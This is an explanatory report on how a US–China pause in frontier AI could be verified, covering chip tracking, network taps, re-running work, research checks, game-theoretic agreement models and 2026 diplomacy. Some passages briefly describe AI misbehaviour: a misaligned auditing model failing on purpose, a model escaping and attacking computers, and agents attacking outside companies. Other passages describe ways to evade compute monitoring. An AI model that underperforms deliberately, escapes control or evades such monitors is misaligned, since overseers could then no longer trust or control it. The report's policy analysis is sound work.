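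A chip could also report its own location by answering a signal from a server at a known place. The delay would show the greatest distance the chip could be from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key so that no other device could answer for it. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply from another device, which Scher and Thiergart regard as the main security problem. The method would spare owners a visit from inspectors, but it requires new chips or an extra processor beside each old one.

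Plan A would eventually move nearly all AI chips, old and new, into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. Fewer sites make it practical to guard each one and check its wiring. But if companies learn to train across many small sites, inspectors can't ignore those sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip cluster that could take part in a large run, and their argument implies that inspectors may have to watch even smaller ones. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit a data centre without entering a military base.

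### Telling training from inference

Once the chips are in a known building, the inspector has to find out what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of all the work the chips have done, the inspector checks that it is accurate, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

An inspector can leave only a very small share of a site's computing unexplained. At a site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, an unexplained 1% of the chips' time is enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 12 days. To rule out a run of that size over a whole year, the inspector must account for about 99.97% of the site's capacity.

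| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Owners can add them to existing sites; the analysis is unsolved | A training run can imitate the power use of other work |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Training methods that exchange little data |
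| Network taps at the edge of the site | What goes in and what comes out | Suitable parts are on sale | Signals hidden in the timing or format of messages |
| Network taps inside the site | What the chips send one another | Needs more development | Enormous data rates; copper cables are hard to tap |
| Re-running a sample of work | That the declared program produced the recorded result | Engineers are building a pilot on one rack | Secrets may leak from the computer that does the checking |
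| Security features in the chips | Which code and model each chip ran | Basic versions are common; robust ones are unsolved | The inspector has to trust the chip's maker |

Power use is a poor guide to what chips are computing when their owner wants to mislead. One experimenter had Anthropic's Fable write a training program whose power use, when plotted, traced the outline of a reclining man. A power sensor can still show that chips are working when the register lists them as idle, so it is useful for estimating how much computing they do in total.

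Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips can slow training far more than inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and a very slow one to the outside. To train a model across many groups, each group has to send the others its changes to every parameter. With a trillion parameters at one byte each, that takes about 28 hours over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, while a customer's question and the model's answer take up only a few thousand bytes. However, researchers have found ways to compress the changes and send them less often. A rough calculation from smaller runs suggests that this could cut the slowdown to about tenfold, though nobody has tried it across thousands of groups.

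Network taps and re-running work together. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The owner declares what the chips are doing, including the code, data and models.
2. Taps record the time of each message and turn its contents into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message. The inspector receives the fingerprints but not the messages.
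3. The owner keeps the messages, or enough information to recreate them.
4. Later the inspector checks whether the fingerprints fit the declaration. For a random sample, the owner has to produce the original messages, and a secure computer runs the work again to see whether it gives the same result.

A small sample can be enough, because a large training run involves many pieces of work. If the inspector checks one piece in a thousand, a cheat with 1,000 false pieces has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999^1000). With 5,000 false pieces, the chance is 0.7%. Re-running requires the two computers to agree exactly, and AI chips often give slightly different results when they add numbers in a different order. Software that keeps the order the same avoids this but slows the work, by 5% according to one developer.

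Security features inside the chips could in principle give the most precise record. But Baker and colleagues warn that a state would have to trust every supplier that could have put a backdoor in the chip, and that owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. A compromise is to put a separate secure processor next to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips, but there has been little visible progress since.

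### One or two years, and a few per cent

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare, and discloses that it has recommended grants to organisations building it. Much of the equipment already exists in other industries, such as the fast network taps used by stock exchanges, but in mid-2026 the work on AI was still at the scale of single racks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot the firm is building to try taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

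Taps at the edge of a site, where traffic is light, therefore seem possible within two years, but that looks optimistic for a full system that has survived attacks by a hostile state. Cankaya expects it to take at least a year before anyone can manufacture taps for the copper cables inside racks. Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort in their table of what is verifiable.

Money is less of an obstacle. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a site would add less than 0.01% to its initial cost (under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre), and taps inside it about 0.2–1.5% ($20–150 million). Cankaya's second paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is a draft design for MIRI. Its target is to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. The estimates for taps fit that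 target fairly well, but they leave out guards, inspectors and the computers that re-run the work.

A technical critic of Plan A questioned what inspectors could prove by re-running work, since a training run also gives the same result twice. One of the plan's contributors replied that chips could run only approved code with approved models, so inspectors would only have to check that each sample was on the approved list. This works for a complete stop on training, but it would be harder to apply if companies could continue some research, because researchers change their code constantly.

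The critic also worried about secrets leaking from the computer that re-runs the work. Engineers might be able to limit hidden signals from that computer to about a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take 250 years to leak, but a two-page description of a new training method would take less than a minute. The contributor agreed that this was a potential problem and that nobody had solved it yet.

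Plan A also proposes wiping each rack's memory from time to time, so that a hidden training run would lose its progress. In a first test, engineers took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched. The contributor suggested keeping storage drives outside the racks and thought this might cut the time to under an hour.

The two also discussed zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that could show that a chip ran an approved model without revealing the model. In the critic's experiments, a proof took over a million times as much computing as the work itself. A site that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one token in a billion, which might be enough for random checks. Specialists had told the contributor that long conversations would increase the computing needed by several more orders of magnitude, but the critic doubted this. Cankaya keeps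 such proofs as a backup plan until they need less computing.

### Checking that research has stopped

All these methods detect large amounts of computing, but a person can have an idea for a better algorithm without using any. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 ways to check that forbidden research has stopped, but it does not settle which research a government should forbid.

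Testing an idea often takes very little compute. Scher cites a study of the new algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithms with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so researchers could have developed that half on hardware the draft would not monitor. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find all clusters of that size.

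Inspectors have two advantages. First, researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips, because many ideas that look good in a small experiment fail in a large one. Second, few people can do this work. Scher's overall estimate is in the tens of thousands worldwide. If governments made the research a crime, he expects total effort to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

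For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the company's code and experiment logs and report only whether something breaks the rules, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system is given all the code and logs and that nobody has tricked it. A misaligned system might also fail on purpose. Companies could register their research plans in advance, and five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden work is going on. These statements would take little effort, but they would not stop a determined company.

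Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run on monitored chips and look for undeclared methods. If a hidden group found a better algorithm using a few chips, the review would not expose them, but it would keep them from using the algorithm on the large, monitored clusters where it would be most valuable. Of the technical ideas in the catalogue, this one seems to make the best use of what inspectors can see.

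The most practical ways to find hidden groups are whistleblowing and interviews. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI could add anonymous reporting channels and promise asylum to whistleblowers' families. Governments could also interview researchers and officials, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical plants. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. The Convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

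Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking: chip security, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, some would fail together. If a project's staff are all loyal, for example, there will be no whistleblowers and probably no useful interviews.

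This approach becomes much weaker as AI models take over the research. Scher points out that a hidden project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, with no human experts who might reveal it. Inspectors would have to monitor what models do on nearly every cluster, because inference takes few chips. This is a strong argument for starting any restriction on research before models can do most of it.

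### The surveillance objection

Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train models would also publish basic facts about their work and prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. Critics called these rules Orwellian and compared them to a "global panopticon", a prison in which guards can watch everyone at once. Astral Codex Ten replies that they are ordinary industrial regulation, and compares the registration and inspections to those for makers and sellers of addictive medicines. The blogger guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent.

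The rules would not apply to today's phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world working together, and the largest successful training run across scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. If the amount of consumer hardware roughly doubled, though, the plan suggests capping production or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI. Some readers found this the most worrying part. Games and AI both depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that cannot train AI may also run games poorly. A rule for expensive data-centre chips could gradually extend to powerful home computers.

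Astral Codex Ten acknowledges some losses of freedom. Regulation of the chip industry would go from average to among the strictest of any industry, there might be a temporary tax on consumer hardware, and from 2030 companies could no longer train new models that anyone could download. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models.

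The reply is convincing about registering chips, but it does not cover the checks on research. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sting operations, and classifiers that scan users' prompts and models' answers. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even re-running work conflicts somewhat with privacy. Under Plan A, consumer AI services would ideally keep no data, but re-running requires an owner to keep users' messages at least until the inspector has chosen a sample. A law could limit the loss of privacy by making owners delete everything outside the sample within days and by forbidding inspectors to pass anything else to the police.

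### Auditors at home and inspectors from abroad

A country that wants to check only its own companies can start by placing auditors inside them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors inside an AI company could read the code, see which jobs are running on each cluster and ask employees what each job is for. The company and the auditors answer to the same courts, so a company can sue if its secrets leak, and the government can prosecute managers who lie. Scher and Thiergart stress that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Embedded auditors could therefore use today's tools to enforce most of the rules in the last section, such as a limit on the share of compute for research. They could still miss violations if there were too few of them or if they came to depend on the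 company's explanations.

Auditors appointed by Washington would not reassure Beijing, or vice versa. Cankaya assumes that a rival's government and all its companies may be working together to break the agreement, and that the inspecting side may be trying to steal the models it is supposed to check. Under those assumptions, neither side can trust a chip it did not make itself, even after examining it.

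Cankaya proposes that each side build its own simple devices for the same job and compare the results. The owner would receive a copy of everything the inspector's taps send out, and could then see that nothing else was leaving the site. Guards and cameras would monitor who enters and which machines they touch, and sensors would check for radio signals or sounds that could carry hidden data. Inspectors would work in teams of people with different backgrounds and watch one another. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes.

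False alarms would also matter more between states. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest sample in a million fails because of a hardware error, a system that checks a million samples a day will wrongly flag an innocent country about once a day. If a flagged country can always blame a fault, real cheating becomes easier to excuse. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what the owner must reveal after each kind of mismatch, and test the system long enough to know how often it makes mistakes.

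Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that countries facing a common danger would still have to settle who may inspect computers linked to the military. Better taps would not resolve this. If countries exempt their military data centres, each can suspect that the other has moved the forbidden work there. Without that exemption, each has to let the other's inspectors into some of its most secret buildings.

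## Agreement between rival states

The United States could pause alone, without letting Chinese inspectors into its secret buildings, but it might lose its lead. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea for this reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which quotes him, thinks it would be more foolish not to find out whether China would cooperate.

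Amodei makes a more careful version of the objection. He writes in his November essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also wants to use some of the American lead to slow down. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He hopes to gain that time without giving up the lead, so he wants the United States to talk to China about safety and keep its export controls on chips. Anthropic had already argued in May that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

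How much the American lead matters depends partly on whether anyone can control the resulting AI. If its makers can control the first superintelligence, it matters a great deal which government they answer to, but a country gains nothing by building one that nobody can control. MIRI expects that nobody will be able to control it, and so accepts that its proposed agreement would give up the American lead. The importance of the lead also depends on how fast China would catch up.

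### How long a lone pause could last

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. It puts Chinese companies only four to eight months behind, but thinks much of their progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using American algorithms, so they would gradually run out of things to copy during a pause.

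Copying is common in AI. According to Lawfare, Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

Gan has a formula for the effect. Suppose a follower closes a fixed amount of the gap each month through its own research, a, and also closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains by copying, δ. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

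T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δ × G₀ / a

The number u is the ratio of what the follower learns by copying to what it learns from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is learning four times as much by copying. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

To turn a six-month lead into a catch-up time of a year, u must be about 3.9 and δ about 13% a month. The follower then starts by closing the gap at a rate of 17% of its original size per month, and ends at only about 3%. After six months, when it would have caught up at its starting speed, nearly a third of the gap remains. The result is quite sensitive to the share of progress that comes from copying:

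| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

MIRI's estimate of six months would be right if Chinese companies learned nothing from American ones. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year requires Chinese companies to get about four fifths of their progress by copying. Nobody has measured the true share. Gan calculated the four fifths from the one-year estimate, so the formula explains the difference between the two estimates but can't show which is right. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have developed their own new algorithms, which is some reason to expect less than a year.

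A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead for longer. It keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, matching that pace takes only 0.86% of the leader's compute, but the follower ends up almost level, and the leader would have no time to react to a surprise. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research, its lead never falls below four and a half months.

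The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing the follower. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to only 13.3. The comparison is rough and leaves out what either policy would cost, but it suggests that protecting models and algorithms from theft deserves at least as much attention as restricting chip exports. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot yet keep out a determined state, so racing ahead could give China the strongest models almost as soon as they exist. If companies improved their security during a slowdown, the lead might even grow.

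A rival that keeps racing also changes which domestic rules are worth having. Gan tested several of them against a follower that is six months behind, does safety research half as productively, and never slows down:

| What the leader does | Chance of a catastrophe caused by either country |
|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% |
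| Allows 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| Lets only older models help with AI research | 87% |
| Keeps its own risk under a monthly ceiling | 97% |

The last two rules reduce the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the total danger. They slow the leader late in the run-up, when its models are already very capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same level with less safety research. This result matters for the AI Futures Project's plan because the group prefers a risk ceiling to any other domestic rule. However, the figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the follower and on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once one country completes the run-up.

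The AI Futures Project still favours slowing down at home first. China might copy the policy because it also wants to avoid an accident, and the experience would help if the two countries later made a deal. If China came close to overtaking the United States, American companies could speed up again. This is a reasonable case for using part of the American lead, but doing so gives the United States a year at most, and a longer pause needs China's agreement.

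### What would make an agreement hold

Gan models such an agreement as a game between two governments, each of which can pause or continue. The value of an outcome to a government depends on the government's chance of avoiding a catastrophe, its share of control over the technology afterwards, and its costs.

Survival is worth 1 and full control another 4, and the two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The full set is:

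| Value to a country | If its rival pauses | If its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

A country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and each gets a payoff of 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with governments in place of companies.

Monitoring can change the outcome because a government that discovers a secret advance in time can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Restarting is a believable threat, because the other government would otherwise be left waiting with 0.6. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay as long as

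p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 is no more than 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%. The time available is the follower's catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start. Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would uncover an advance that was going on. The least that deters a cheat is

ln(2.2 / 1.5) / 12 ≈ 0.032 per month

or one discovery in about 31 months. Both governments also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. An agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and Gan assumes that one unit of monitoring costs each of them 27, so neither would pay for more than 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 per month. Because 0.032 is below 0.056, the agreement is possible at the start.

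In the example, a chance of discovery of only 32% is enough to make a calculating government indifferent between cheating and complying, but a government that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require monitoring six times as intense, far more than either country would pay for. Governments that fear a reckless rival would need cheaper methods of inspection.

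Both governments must also believe that AI is dangerous. If one of them thinks there is no risk of catastrophe whatever anybody does, and Gan's other values stay the same, it values a race at 2.2, mutual restraint at 2.8 and a successful secret advance at 4.2. Deterring it from a secret advance would take monitoring of about 0.10 per month, but it would pay for only 0.022. That government could not reach an agreement with any other, however worried the other was.

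Gan admits having no evidence to guide the values the game assigns to survival and control. In the game, every discovery is true and both sides accept it, which leaves out the false alarms that worry Cankaya. The game includes the money spent on monitoring but not the damage from letting a rival see military secrets. Even with a workable agreement on offer, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

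### Why the agreement runs out of time

During a pause, companies stop improving their models but continue to install chips. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, with these results:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
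|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile when the last column falls below 1.0. This happens at month 18.9, when catch-up time drops below 6.89 months. The gap between the two countries' best models has not changed by then, so an official who watched only the models would see no reason for the agreement to fail.

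The date moves a good deal when the conditions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
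| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

Matched safety research makes mutual restraint safer, so each country has more to lose if the agreement ends. Low monitoring costs matter most when the countries are nearly equal. With equal compute, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, which is too short for the agreement to hold at the assumed monitoring cost but long enough at half that cost. In this model, catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so a halt to making new AI chips would keep it from shrinking further. This is a better reason for a halt than the small amount of compute it would remove.

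Month 18.9 is a poor basis for planning because the result depends on the assumed risks. The game uses milder risks than Gan's main scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With that figure in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody at first. After about six months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, there is less to gain from cooperating and the agreement fails almost at once.

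Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by passing the leader's frozen level. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and meets no response for three years does pass it, but the leader still finishes the run-up first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, that follower gains nothing by cheating. Under all these changes, a long pause still seems to need tighter monitoring each year, or some limit on new chips.

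### 7% or 79%

If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% in one version of Gan's model and 79% in another. In the 7% version, the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes the run-up, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect the world from the other country's. In the 79% version, the second country continues until it also completes the run-up, with its own dangerous models and weaker safety research.

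The optimistic version is hard to rely on because the winner would have to control or disable a rival's AI to end the danger from it, and fear of this drives countries to race. A safer plan is to improve the follower's safety research. If the follower matches the leader's safety research during the 24-month mutual pause, the risk in the optimistic version drops by 39%, from 7% to about 4%. For the pessimistic version, Gan's closest figures are for a 12-month pause by the leader alone. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 94% to 62% if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower instead adopts half of what the leader learns. A government that believes the pessimistic version should therefore want to share its safety results with rivals.

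The great advantage of a mutual pause, if both countries keep to it, is that it can last longer than a lone one. In the optimistic version, mutual and lone pauses of 12 months leave almost the same risk, at 27% and 29%. But a lone pause has to end then, while a mutual pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3%.

### Two designs for an agreement

MIRI's draft and the AI Futures Project's Plan A are the most detailed proposals for a US–China agreement, and both rely on counting and inspecting chips. They differ on what happens to research and on how one country would punish another.

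| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China first, with others joining later |
| Who decides | An Executive Council of the two countries, with a technical body under it | National regulators in each country, with inspectors from the other |
| Capability research | Banned where it leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Slowed, and published in full |
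| Compute | Large training runs banned; chips in monitored sites | Grows in licensed and inspected sites |
| Enforcement | Export controls, sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project | Each side can destroy the other's new compute |
| Length | Until superintelligence is safe, potentially decades | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |

MIRI would give the two leading powers control because no agreement can work without them, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. Other powerful states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the United States and China, encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses. They think a deal between those two alone would not last, because the next country could catch up in a couple of years. A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment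 to make them, then face sanctions. If it kept working towards superintelligence, the members would disrupt its project.

Disruption could mean sabotage, a cyberattack or, at the extreme, war. Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat is believable against a small state with one large site but much less so against a nuclear power, and the two countries most able to build superintelligence both have nuclear weapons. A council of two also can't outvote either member. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would mostly have to rely on restarting its own programme, as in Gan's game.

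Scher and colleagues list other drawbacks. Their agreement would forgo useful AI, cost industry and investors a great deal, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also create some new opportunities for authoritarian government, though they think fewer than the present course does. They believe it could hold back superintelligence if governments adopted it today. But they also think that better algorithms could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. A government could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the use of AI in weapons, without accepting MIRI's view of alignment.

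Plan A would require less of governments. AI development would continue at a controlled pace after a deal in 2029, stop in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", and said that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want its benefits. Each government would keep control of its own companies, which should be easier to accept than an international authority. The two governments would still have to agree on auditors, which the AI Futures Project expects to take longer than it would inside one country. If they needed a deal before inspectors had suitable equipment, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

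Because Plan A lets chips accumulate, a country that broke the agreement could advance extremely fast. The plan would therefore make each government able to destroy the data centres the other builds during the agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. In Gan's terms, destroying all the new chips would return the follower's catch-up time to about 12 months. But this would work only for chips whose location the other side knows, and once both countries had lost their declared chips, a hidden stock would be worth far more. A false alarm could also lead a government to destroy hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment. Governments would need very strong proof before using this power, and that requirement conflicts with the need to act within months.

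Open research is the most disputed part of Plan A. The AI Futures Project wants it because it makes checking easier, lets more people judge whether a system is safe, and removes the commercial reason to look for new algorithms. In the discussion after the plan's release, one critic argued that nearly all technical progress comes from people sharing what they find. He wanted governments to restrict AI knowledge as they once restricted radar, letting only vetted researchers see it. Another commenter replied that if only the two governments had an efficient algorithm for superintelligence, each could run it in secret. Publication would not remove that danger and would let many others run the algorithm too.

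The critic seems right that full publication would speed up any hidden project, and Plan A relies on that project having too few chips to benefit. One contributor to the scenario would rather restrict compute heavily and let algorithm research continue, and guesses that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A also includes an alternative, Plan S, which aims for a much longer stop. One author told the critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The two organisations therefore disagree less than the names of their plans suggest, and mainly about how much governments will accept.

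Neither design fully solves the problem of a country leaving. In 2018, under a new president, the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The agreement then fell apart. An American president can make an agreement with China without the Senate, but a successor can drop it just as easily. A treaty is somewhat harder to abandon, but it needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Leaving openly is still less dangerous than cheating, because the other country can restart on the same day.

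### US–China contacts in late 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to limit how capable their AI becomes.

The US and Chinese presidents agreed to start an official dialogue on AI at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed on a new dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

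At their next meeting, in Washington in late September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which newspapers compared to the nuclear hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two militaries will also work on crisis communications. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

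The hotline could prevent retaliation for an accident. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July, Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident before Beijing responded. But each government reports only what it chooses to, so the hotline cannot uncover a secret advance. A few days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

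Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the dialogue to also cover methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). These methods may prove more useful than the hotline, because two governments that use the same tests can at least agree on whether a model is dangerous. IFP, an American think tank, wants them to go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare verification. Two years of preparation would demand little of either country, and neither would have to promise a pause to start.

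Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than Xi's 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither statement covers AI training.

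Xi and Trump still disagree about international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for joint work on safety in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Xi's position is easier for China to take because China is behind, and rules that slow everyone protect it from falling further back. His call is therefore weak evidence that China would accept inspectors.

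Chips are the hardest part of the relationship. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new limits as a test of the improved relations. In Gan's model, such controls help an agreement by slowing the follower's research, which gives the leader more time to discover cheating. But they may also leave the follower with less control if the two countries race, and its share under an agreement would shrink too. The follower would then gain less by keeping to the agreement and more by cheating. If the leader can expect 60% of the control instead of half, and nothing else changes, the agreement in the example lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9.

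## Who pays for a pause, and who resists it

An agreement with China would also have to withstand opposition at home from companies, lenders and shareholders that have staked very large sums on stronger models. Their losses would depend a good deal on whether companies could keep selling their existing models. Anthropic's accounts are the clearest evidence on this, because the company published them in detail in the autumn of 2026 while preparing to go public.

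### Anthropic without capability research

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under long-term ones, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

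Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year, compute cost $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research. The $9.7 billion is probably the total for all uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts all compute in the second quarter at $5.6 billion, and if research alone had cost $9.7 billion, the first quarter would have cost more than the second. If $9.7 billion was the total, serving customers accounted for about a quarter of it.

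If a halt had let Anthropic drop all its short-term compute in the third quarter and serve customers from the chips it rents under long contracts, it would have saved $5 billion. With no loss of revenue, its operating loss of $0.6 billion would have become a profit of $4.4 billion. The remaining chips would probably have been enough. Compute made up more than half of the $34.5 billion that Anthropic spent in the first nine months, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so it must have cost at least $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting the $5 billion of short-term compute leaves at least $2.6 billion of long-term compute, and serving customers would have required about $1.9 billion.

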